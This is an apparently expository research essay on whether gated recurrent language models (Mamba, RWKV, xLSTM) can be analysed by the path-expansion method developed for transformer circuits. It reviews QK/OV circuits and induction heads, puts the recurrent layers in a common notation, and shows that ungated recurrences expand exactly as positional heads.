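# Can gated recurrent models be analysed as circuits? Path expansion for Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM

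## How a transformer is expanded into paths

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a trained neural network computes and how, at the level of its parameters and activations. Most of the field's work on language models concerns the transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and most large language models since. A transformer moves information between tokens by attention, which gives every position direct access to every earlier one. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are gated recurrent models. They instead carry a fixed-size memory, called the state, from one token to the next and update it through gates, which are quantities computed from the input that multiply a signal.

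*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, shows how to expand the weights of a small transformer into a sum of interpretable end-to-end terms. No complete counterpart appears to exist for gated recurrent models. How much of one is possible depends on which steps of the derivation still hold without attention.

### Embeddings, the residual stream and logits

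A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has roughly 50,000 entries in that paper's models. Each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has a one at the token's index and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix $W_E$ maps this to a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers, which is the initial value of the residual stream. The residual stream is a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the stream to logits, one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

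A transformer has two kinds of layer between its embedding and unembedding. Attention layers consist of several heads, which move information between positions. MLP layers process each position separately, using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs and studied attention-only models with zero, one and two layers, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each.

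The residual stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another. If one layer writes with $W_O^1$ and a later one reads with $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ is an implicit connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Such products are called virtual weights. The stream also has no preferred coordinates, because rotating it and every matrix that reads from or writes to it in the same way leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A single entry of one of these matrices therefore has no meaning by itself. The model's inputs and outputs are tokens, which are interpretable, so we multiply matrices together until the product runs from tokens to tokens.

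Activations are easy to record, but each one holds for only one text, whereas the weights are the same for all texts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the aim of studying weights as reading a network the way one reads a program, with a description of its computation that does not depend on context.

### One layer, multiplied out

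Textbooks present an attention head in three steps. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. The head computes a value vector at each position, mixes the values according to the attention pattern, and projects the result back into the stream:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i .$$

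Given $A$, all three steps are linear, and they act on different sides of the data. If $x$ is a table with one row per position, $W_V$ and $W_O$ act within a row while $A$ mixes the rows. The three steps therefore collapse into one:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x .$$

In the tensor product $\otimes$, the left factor acts across positions and the right factor acts on the vector at each position. A head uses $A$ to select the positions it reads from and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ to determine what it moves.

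The attention pattern is $A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$, up to a fixed scaling and a mask that blocks later positions. The query and key matrices occur only in the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, so queries and keys, like values, are intermediate results that the analysis can do without. Both $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ matrices of rank only $d_{\text{head}}$. Because $W_{OV}$ has such low rank, a head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out.

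Implementations usually stack the results of all heads and multiply the stack by one big output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head shows that this is the same as running the heads independently and adding up their outputs. A one-layer model is then a product of three factors, for unembedding, attention layer and embedding, and one can multiply it out:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E) = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

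Path expansion rewrites a product with one factor per layer as a sum with one term per path from an input token to an output logit.

The term $W_U W_E$ is the direct path, on which a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. It moves no information between positions, so it can only express which token tends to follow which. A model with no layers consists of this term alone and can at best approximate bigram statistics. In larger models, the direct path represents the bigrams that the rest of the model does not, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

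Each head term involves two matrices that have the vocabulary on both sides:

$$\text{QK circuit: } W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E, \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit: } W_U W_{OV}^h W_E .$$

An entry of the QK circuit gives the attention score between the present token and an earlier one. An entry of the OV circuit gives the change in an output token's logit per unit of attention to that earlier token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the present token, with anything in between, make a particular next token more or less likely. In one of the paper's examples, "keep … in mind", the QK circuit makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit uses that attention to raise the logit of "mind".

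The same factoring leads to a characteristic error. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the source token's effect on the output does not depend on the present token. Elhage and colleagues found many such cases by reading the tables. They are a decent early example of using a model's weights to explain a failure that looks senseless from its behaviour alone.

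The tables mostly show copying, where attention to a token raises the logit of that same token. The paper detects copying automatically from the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect because some tokens can lower their own logits even when all the eigenvalues are positive. Later work on small models still uses the two tables. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), for example, bases its spectral analysis on these matrices.

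Encoding position makes the formulas more complicated, but they still hold. The 2021 models add position information just before computing queries and keys, so it affects where a head reads but never enters the stream. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies a one-layer, one-head model that adds learned position vectors to the stream, and splits the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path each into a token part and a position part. Rotary embeddings, now the common method, encode position by rotating queries and keys. The attention pattern then depends on position only through the distance between two tokens, and the OV matrix stays a single fixed matrix, as *RoVE* (2026) notes.

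### Freezing the attention patterns

The expanded formula is nonlinear in the tokens, though it looks linear, because each $A^h$ depends on them. To deal with this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text, recording every attention pattern the first time and forcing each head to use its recorded pattern the second time. The output is the same in both runs. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the one-hot tokens, so they are the sum of one vector of logits from the token at each position.

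The linear map is exact only for the text that produced the frozen attention patterns. In the real model, changing a token also changes the patterns, through a softmax over a bilinear form. A token can therefore influence the output both through the information attention carries from it and through its effect on the patterns, but the linear map captures only the first. This omission matters more in models with several layers than in a one-layer model, where the scores behind the patterns come from one fixed table over the vocabulary that an analyst can inspect separately.

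(If every pattern happens to read from a fixed offset, such as always the previous token, nothing needs freezing and the head terms add up to an ordinary convolution.)

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

Adding a second attention layer adds a factor to the product, and multiplying out gives the direct path, one term for each single head in either layer, and a new kind of term for each pair:

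$$(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big).$$

Here a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. This is called V-composition because the first head's output feeds the second head's values. The pair behaves like one additional head, a virtual attention head, with the pattern $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Two heads that each read the previous token make a virtual head that reads two tokens back. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

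An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition). Neither shows up as a separate term in the expansion of the logits, because both work inside the pattern $A^{h_2}$. To see them one has to expand the attention scores. Write $e_i$ for the embedded token at position $i$. The stream that the second layer reads is $e_i$ plus the outputs of the first-layer heads, and the score is a product of two such sums, one for the query position and one for the key position. Multiplying out gives terms with a first-layer head on neither side, on the query side, on the key side, or on both. For a single first-layer head $h_1$, the term with the head on the key side only is

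$$e_i^T \, W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \sum_k A^{h_1}_{jk} e_k .$$

Suppose $h_1$ is a previous-token head, so that $A^{h_1}_{jk}$ is close to one for $k = j-1$ and close to zero elsewhere. The term becomes $e_i^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} e_{j-1}$, which compares the present token with the token at position $j-1$. If the matrix $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ gives high scores to identical tokens, the second head attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the present token. If its OV circuit also copies, the head predicts that this token will come next, so in a text that contains "A B" and later "A", it predicts "B".

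That is an induction head, the main discovery of the two-layer analysis. A one-layer copying head can only make a token more likely where it was already plausible, whereas an induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics can't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights and found that both the OV circuit and the K-composition term of the QK circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. They raise the concern that this is circular, since they had chosen these heads for their large K-composition. But a large composition term could have had negative or mixed eigenvalues, so the positive sign is still evidence.

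Real previous-token heads attend to the previous token less exclusively than the derivation assumes. In the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes, one such head puts only around 60% of its attention on the previous token.

Induction also shows what frozen attention patterns leave out. The head attends to $j$ because of the token at $j-1$. An analysis with frozen patterns doesn't count this effect, since the token was only matched and never carried to the output.

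### How much the longer paths matter

To measure composition from weights alone, the paper multiplies the relevant matrices of two heads and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

less the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The original diagram showed K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads, and nothing else of any size.

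That diagram was wrong and was later corrected, though the bug affected no other figure. To save computation, the library used for the analysis had reordered the matrices in the product. This is valid for computing traces and eigenvalues, but it changes the Frobenius norm. As a result, the original diagram showed roughly how much an induction head's query draws on the subspace that the earlier head writes to, a quantity that picks out induction and filters out other composition. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

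Small individual terms could still add up, and there are a lot of virtual heads. An ordinary ablation, which sets an activation to zero, is no use for checking this, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation and has no activation of its own. The paper's way round the problem is to run the model several times with frozen patterns:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
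2. Run it again with the saved patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss. Only the direct path has reached the logits.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns forced. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved on the previous run. Record the loss. The logits now contain the direct path and all single-head terms.
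4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets in paths through one more head.

In a two-layer model, the fourth run restores the full output. The difference between successive losses is the marginal contribution of paths with exactly $n$ heads, which can be measured this way without writing out each term.

In the small two-layer model, the virtual heads made little difference to the loss, but the single-head terms mattered, especially those of the second layer. The faulty diagram doesn't affect this result, which comes from measured losses. However, the procedure cannot show how much Q- and K-composition reduce the loss. Because the attention patterns stay frozen at their true values, that benefit first enters on the third run, mixed in with the effect of the single-head terms. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also predicts that virtual heads will matter more in larger models.

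### Where the expansion stops

MLP layers are the biggest gap. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and since many heads interact with them, Elhage and colleagues put the share of parameters that one can understand without them at less than a third. One can expand the paths from the tokens up to the input of the first MLP's neurons, and from the last MLP's neurons to the logits. Between the two stands a nonlinear function, and a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values, so the paths no longer separate. (Bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input, are a way around this.)

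Layer normalisation is a milder problem. Before each layer reads from the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by its spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed affine map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by one number, which depends on the token and its context. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) proves that normalisation before a layer only rescales everything written at a token by a common factor. It therefore preserves the relative sizes of paths through the same normalisation steps, but the 2021 paper warns that paths through different sets of layers are not easily comparable.

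The tables are also very large. With 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where every step is clear but there is far too much to keep in one's head. Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair, and QK scores for different present tokens have no common scale.

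Turner, Wu and Batson have since found that large entries can be noise even when the expansion is exact. They trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation, replaced its MLP with a transcoder (a sparser substitute trained to reproduce the MLP's output from more interpretable units), and expanded everything into virtual weights. The original 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. They then ranked the weights by estimated effect on the output distribution, which takes data as well as weights. Deleting the bottom 70% by this ranking raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, far less than deleting the same share by raw size. Even so, nearly half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average, which leaves tens of millions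 of weights to interpret.

A path expansion of a recurrent model would need three properties that attention-only transformers have. First, the output would have to be a sum over paths. The residual stream supplies the outer part of that sum for any layer that writes to it linearly. Second, within the layer, the factors that set where a position reads would have to be separable from the matrices that set what it receives, as $A$ is separable from $W_{OV}$. Third, these factors and matrices would have to be computable from the weights, over the vocabulary, without running the model on a text. This third requirement is already harder to meet in a two-layer transformer, because second-layer scores depend on first-layer patterns. In a gated recurrent model, the difficulty starts at the first layer, because how much of an earlier token remains in the state depends on the gate values at every token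 in between.

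## The layers of Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM in one notation

Mamba comes from the state space models of control theory, RWKV from attempts to do attention without the softmax, and xLSTM from the LSTM, a recurrent network of the 1990s. Their papers use some of the same symbols for different things. For example, $C$ is a vector for reading the state in the Mamba papers and the state itself in the xLSTM papers. Most of the layers still fit a single recurrence.

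### A common template

Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at token $t$, after the normalisation that precedes the layer. The layer computes some content $u_t$ from it and then runs

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_{\text{out}}\,(g_t \odot y_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the state and $A_t$ is the transition, which multiplies the old state. The write vector $B_t$ determines where in the state the new content goes, and the read vector $C_t$ determines what the layer reads from the state. The output gate $g_t$ multiplies the result entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$), and $W_{\text{out}}$ projects it back into the residual stream.

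In the simplest case, $u_t$ is one number, called a channel, and $h_t$ is a vector of $N$ numbers. Real layers run many channels side by side. A head is a group of $P$ channels with the same $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. Its states are the columns of an $N \times P$ matrix $H_t$, and $u_t$ and $y_t$ become vectors of length $P$:

$$H_t = A_t H_{t-1} + B_t u_t^\top, \qquad y_t^\top = C_t H_t .$$

In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) match $C_t$ to the query in attention, $B_t$ to the key and $u_t$ to the value. This works because the recurrence, unrolled over time, is a weighted sum over past tokens, like attention.

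If $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are the same at every token, the layer is time-invariant. Gated models compute at least some of them from the input. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tested the effect of this on a selective copying task, where the model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among filler. A time-invariant layer got 18.3% right, and the same setup got 97.0% when the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ were computed from the input. A time-invariant layer inside the full Mamba block, which has an output gate, reached only 56.4%. The output gate acts within a token and can't change what passes between tokens. Input-dependence makes these layers hard to expand, but it also makes them useful, at least on this task.

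### One token through a Mamba block

The original Mamba block, now usually called Mamba-1, processes a token as follows.

1. Input projection. Two matrices produce $p_t = W_x x_t$ and $z_t = W_z x_t$, each typically with twice as many entries as the stream. The first becomes the content and the second the output gate.
2. Short convolution. Each channel of $p_t$ is replaced with a weighted sum of its own values at the present token and the few tokens before it. The weights are learned constants.
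3. SiLU. The block applies $\text{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$ to every entry, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid. The result is the content $u_t$.
4. Step size, write vector and read vector. The block computes $B_t = W_B u_t$, $C_t = W_C u_t$ and $\Delta_t = \text{softplus}(W_\Delta u_t + b)$, where $\text{softplus}(a) = \ln(1+e^a)$ keeps the step size $\Delta_t$ positive. Every channel has its own step size, but all channels share $B_t$ and $C_t$.
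5. State update. For one channel, entry $n$ of the state becomes
$$h_t[n] = e^{\Delta_t a_n} h_{t-1}[n] + \Delta_t B_t[n]\, u_t ,$$
where $a_n$ is a learned negative number that does not depend on the input.
6. Read. The channel's output is $y_t = \sum_n C_t[n]\, h_t[n]$.
7. Output gate. The block multiplies $y_t$ by $\text{SiLU}(z_t)$, entry by entry.
8. Output projection. $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream, and the block adds it there.

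In the template, $A_t$ is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries $e^{\Delta_t a_n}$, a separate set for each channel, and the write vector is $\Delta_t B_t$. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both forgetting and writing. With $a_n = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old entry and adds the new content with weight 0.01, whereas a step size of 3 keeps about 5% and adds the new content with weight 3. The values $a_n$ are initialised to $-1, -2, -3, \ldots$, so one channel holds entries with different memory spans. At a constant step size of 0.01, a token's contribution halves about every 69 tokens in the first entry and about every 7 in the tenth.

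Since $\Delta_t$ is the softplus of a number $s_t$, the decay is $e^{\Delta_t a_n} = \sigma(-s_t)^{|a_n|}$, a sigmoid raised to a fixed power. For $a_n = -1$ this is an ordinary LSTM forget gate. Gu and Dao prove that if the state also has only one entry and $B_t = 1$, the recurrence reduces to $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t u_t$ with $g_t = \sigma(s_t)$.

The theorem holds for the update rule in their paper, which differs from the rule in their code. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the released implementations of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use the simpler write weight $\Delta_t$ given in step 5. In the theorem's special case, this changes the write weight from $g_t$ to $-\ln(1-g_t)$. The two are nearly equal when the gate is almost closed, but at $g_t = 0.95$ the write weight in the code is about 3 instead of 0.95. Anyone computing paths from trained weights needs the code's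 version.

Two features make this block harder to expand than an attention head. First, an attention head's values are a linear function of the normalised stream, whereas Mamba-1 first applies the SiLU of step 3, whose argument is a sum over several tokens and over everything that earlier layers have written. An MLP presents the same obstacle, as expected, because Gu and Dao designed the block by merging a recurrent layer with an MLP. Second, $u_t$ is both the content and the source of $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, so the present token's contribution to its own output is a product of five functions of the input: $C_t$, $B_t$, $\Delta_t$, $u_t$ and $\text{SiLU}(z_t)$.

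### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Mamba-2 replaces the diagonal transition with a single number per head, $A_t = \alpha_t I$ with $\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t a}$, and uses heads of 64 or 128 channels. Dao and Gu made this change to speed up training, which can then run mostly as matrix multiplication, and accepted a slight loss of expressive power. The change also makes the layer easier to analyse, because all the channels in a head weight the past tokens the same way, as in an attention head. Mamba-1, in their terms, has heads of one channel each, so every channel weights the past tokens differently. With a stream of 2,048 dimensions, an expansion factor of two and 64 channels per head, Mamba-2 has 64 decay values per token, compared with $4{,}096 \times N$ for Mamba-1 at the same width.

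Mamba-2 also computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ directly from the block's input, in parallel with the content, which is closer to how attention computes queries, keys and values. It applies SiLU to $B_t$ and $C_t$ and adds a normalisation after the output gate. In the default design all heads share one $B_t$ and one $C_t$, so they differ in what they read only through their step sizes and decays, whereas each transformer head has its own QK matrix.

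Mamba-3 changes the recurrence itself. Lahoti and colleagues derive a more accurate way of turning a continuous-time system into discrete steps, and the result has three terms:

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \beta_t B_{t-1} u_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t u_t,$$

The decay $\alpha_t$ has the same form as in Mamba-2, except that the layer also computes the negative number $a$ in its exponent from the input. Another input-dependent number, $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, divides the step size between the two writes. The present token gets the weight $\gamma_t = \lambda_t \Delta_t$, and the previous token gets the remainder multiplied by the decay, $\beta_t = \alpha_t (1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t$. Setting $\lambda_t = 1$ gives the Mamba-2 recurrence. Otherwise each token is written to the state twice, once immediately and once at the next token. The template still covers this if the state also holds the previous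 token's write, $B_{t-1}u_{t-1}$.

The other change is a complex-valued state, which is equivalent to a real state whose entries rotate in pairs. The transition becomes $\alpha_t R_t$, where $R_t$ consists of $2 \times 2$ rotation blocks with angles that depend on the input. Rotations in one plane commute, so the angles add up over time. Lahoti and colleagues prove that leaving the state unrotated and rotating $B_t$ and $C_t$ by the accumulated angle is equivalent. This is rotary position encoding, except that the angle depends on which tokens lie in between, not just how many. The rotations let the layer compute parity (whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s) by turning the state half a circle at each 1. Mamba-3 scored 100 on this task (in accuracy scaled so that guessing gives about zero), against 0.9 for Mamba-2 and 2.3 for Mamba-3 without the rotations.

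Mamba-3 normalises $B_t$ and $C_t$, adds a learned constant vector to each, and drops the short convolution together with its SiLU activation. Dropping the convolution and SiLU is one of the smaller changes, but it may help path expansion most because it makes the content a linear projection of the normalised stream, as in attention. In a 440-million-parameter model, the constants and the three-term recurrence together lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 15.72, and putting the convolution back raised it slightly, to 15.85. The learned constants also split each product of a read vector with a write vector into four terms, one of which depends on the input only through the decays and rotations.

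### RWKV-6

RWKV is an open-source project under the Linux Foundation. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, describe its sixth version, which calls the read vector receptance, $r_t$, and uses the names key and value for $k_t$ and $v_t$. In the present notation, with the value as the content, a head computes

$$H_t = \text{diag}(w_t)\, H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad y_t^\top = r_t^\top \big(H_{t-1} + \text{diag}(\rho)\, k_t v_t^\top\big).$$

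The decay $w_t = \exp(-\exp(d_t))$ has one entry per key channel, each between 0 and 1. The vector $\rho$ is a learned constant, the "bonus", which weights the present token separately. The layer therefore reads the state before updating it, and unlike in Mamba, the decay at token $t$ does not affect the output at that token.

There is no step size, so how much a head writes is not tied to how much it forgets. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that entries of the state can grow into the thousands. A LayerNorm rescales each head's output before the output gate $\text{SiLU}(g_t)$ and the output projection.

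RWKV computes its keys, values and receptance from token-shifted inputs, which mix each channel of $x_t$ with the same channel of $x_{t-1}$. In RWKV-5 the proportions are learned constants, so the shift is linear. In RWKV-6 they depend on both tokens through a small network with a tanh, so the inputs to the keys, values, receptance and decay are all gated. RWKV-7 goes back to constants for speed. In either form, a single head's key can contain information about the previous token, which in a transformer requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

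### The matrix memory of xLSTM

xLSTM comes from the group of Sepp Hochreiter, one of the inventors of the LSTM, at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, introduce two layers, of which the mLSTM fits the template. A later paper, *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025), gives its full equations, including an extra state whose only purpose is to keep exponentials from overflowing. That state cancels from the output, so one can leave it out, as *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) does:

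$$H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + i_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t, \qquad \tilde y_t = \frac{H_t^\top q_t}{\max(|n_t^\top q_t|,\, 1)} .$$

The query $q_t$ (with a fixed scaling included), the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$ are linear in the layer's input. The forget gate $f_t$ is a sigmoid, the input gate $i_t$ is an exponential, and both are scalars for each head. The transition is therefore $f_t I$, as in Mamba-2, but a separate gate, $i_t$, sets how strongly each token is written to the state. Because $i_t$ is an exponential, a token can get a weight far above one and outweigh what the head stored earlier. The layer then normalises $\tilde y_t$ and multiplies it by a sigmoid output gate.

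The normaliser $n_t$ follows the same recurrence as $H_t$, with the constant 1 in place of the value, so an mLSTM head is a ratio of two outputs of the template. In the version that Beck and colleagues (2025) write down, the denominator is one positive number per head and token. The normalisation right after the division removes the overall scale, so the denominator cancels except for the effect of the small constant that such layers usually add to avoid division by zero. The division still matters to anyone interpreting $\tilde y_t$ itself.

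### Two layers that need more

RWKV-7 has a transition that is not diagonal. In the present notation it is

$$A_t = \text{diag}(w_t) - (a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)\,\hat\kappa_t^\top,$$

where $\hat\kappa_t$ is a key of unit length and $a_t$ has entries between 0 and 1. The subtracted term erases what the state holds under that key, a variant of the delta rule. The template holds formally, but the entries of the state no longer evolve separately, and the order of the transitions matters.

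xLSTM's other layer, the sLSTM, breaks the template. Its gates and its content depend on the layer's own previous output as well as on the input, so $A_t$ and $B_t$ are not available until the layer has processed every earlier token. This affects a minority of layers in a typical model. In the configuration that Beck and colleagues (2024) write as xLSTM[7:1], 42 of 48 blocks are mLSTM and 6 are sLSTM.

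### Open-weight models with these layers

Purely recurrent models with public weights are fairly small. The RWKV project has released seven RWKV-7 models with 0.1 to 2.9 billion parameters, and its largest RWKV-5 model has 7.5 billion. Larger models tend to be hybrids with some attention layers. Lahoti and colleagues cite 2025 reports by the Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent Hunyuan teams, among others, on large hybrids that use Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, another gated layer with a delta rule.

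The Mamba-3 paper predicts that recurrent layers will appear mostly in hybrids with attention, because a fixed-size state is bad at retrieving details. On SWDE, a test of extracting information from semi-structured text, the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 scored 28.5, while a comparable transformer scored 48.9. A hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers to each attention layer scored 58.5. A path expansion of a hybrid would contain attention heads and recurrent heads in the same sum, since both write to the residual stream.

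### Where nonlinearity enters

If $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and $g_t$ were constants and the content were linear in the stream, all of these layers would be linear, apart from normalisation. The table lists every source of nonlinearity except the normalisation before each layer and any separate MLP layers.

| Layer | Activation of the gates | Activation of content, write or read vector | Products of gate and content at one token | Product of transitions over time | Normalisation inside the layer | Gates depend on the layer's own earlier state |
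|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | softplus and exponential (step size, decay); SiLU (output gate) | SiLU on $u_t$, before $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ | $\Delta_t B_t u_t$; $C_t h_t$; output gate | one factor per channel and state entry | optional LayerNorm | no |
| Mamba-2 | as Mamba-1 | SiLU on $u_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ | as Mamba-1 | one factor per head | after the output gate | no |
| Mamba-3 | as Mamba-2, plus $\lambda_t$ and the sine and cosine of the angles | none | as Mamba-2, plus $\beta_t B_{t-1}u_{t-1}$ | one factor per head, times rotations | on $B_t$ and $C_t$; in some hybrids also on the output | no |
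| RWKV-6 | double exponential (decay); tanh (decay, token shift); SiLU (output gate) | none | token shift; $k_t v_t^\top$; $r_t^\top H_{t-1}$; output gate | one factor per key channel | LayerNorm per head | no |
| mLSTM | sigmoid (forget, output); exponential (input) | none | $i_t k_t v_t^\top$; $H_t^\top q_t$; output gate | one factor per head | division by the normaliser, then LayerNorm or RMSNorm | no |
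| RWKV-7 | sigmoid and exponential (decay); tanh; sigmoid ($a_t$, output gate) | none | as RWKV-6 with a linear token shift, plus the erasing term | full matrices, whose order matters | unit-length key; LayerNorm per head | no |
| sLSTM | exponential (input); sigmoid or exponential (forget); sigmoid (output) | on the content | input gate times content; output gate | one factor per memory cell | division by the normaliser | yes |

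The SiLU on the content can be handled like the gates, because $\text{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$ is a product of the content $a$ and a gate $\sigma(a)$. It becomes linear in $a$ if we record $\sigma(a)$ and hold it fixed.

The product over time has no counterpart in a single attention layer. For the diagonal layers it simplifies, because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. In Mamba-2 the state shrinks between tokens $j$ and $t$ by a factor of $\exp\big(a \sum_{m=j+1}^{t} \Delta_m\big)$, so each token from $j+1$ to $t$ adds only its step size to a running total. In RWKV-7 the transitions are matrices that do not commute, so their product cannot be reduced to such a total.

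The last column shows how much text one needs to compute a gate. In every layer except the sLSTM, the gates at a token depend only on the layer's input at that token and, where there is a convolution or a token shift, at a few tokens before it. Mamba-3 has neither, so each gate in its first layer depends only on the current token. One could compute the gate's value for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in a vocabulary from the weights, much as one computes a QK table. With a token shift, the table would need an entry for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion. Even a complete table of gates would not give the weight of a path, which also depends on the tokens between the path's start and end.

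## Time-invariant recurrences, which expand exactly

A recurrent layer without gates meets all three requirements for a path expansion. Several published models have such layers, and Mamba descends directly from them. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, the first model to solve Path-X, a task with inputs of 16,384 steps. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) simplified S4 to S4D, which has a diagonal transition. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) showed that the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) reaches similar accuracy without the continuous-time formulation.

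### From recurrence to convolution

With constant weights, the recurrence is

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t .$$

Here $A$ is the transition, not an attention pattern, and $u_t$ holds all the channels at once, so $B$ and $C$ are matrices. Starting from an empty state, $h_1 = Bu_1$, then $h_2 = ABu_1 + Bu_2$, then $h_3 = A^2Bu_1 + ABu_2 + Bu_3$, and in general

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} K_k\, u_{t-k}, \qquad K_k = C A^k B .$$

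This is a convolution, and the matrices $K_0, K_1, K_2, \ldots$ are its kernel. The content from $k$ tokens back enters through $K_k$, whatever the tokens in between are.

Let $S_k$ be the matrix that shifts a sequence by $k$ positions, with ones where the row index exceeds the column index by $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$y = \Big(\sum_k S_k \otimes C A^k B\Big)\, u .$$

Each term has the form of an attention head. $S_k$ is the attention pattern, which always attends exactly $k$ tokens back, and $CA^kB$ is the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues state this identity for convolutions in general, to show that attention generalises them. By the same identity, a time-invariant recurrent layer is a set of positional heads, one for each offset.

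If linear maps $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ connect the layer to the residual stream, and nothing nonlinear intervenes, a one-layer model is

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_k S_k \otimes \big(W_U W_{\text{out}}\, C A^k B\, W_{\text{in}} W_E\big).$$

Each offset $k$ has one table over the vocabulary, which gives the effect of a token $k$ positions back on every output logit. We can compute all these tables from the weights without freezing anything, and they hold for every text.

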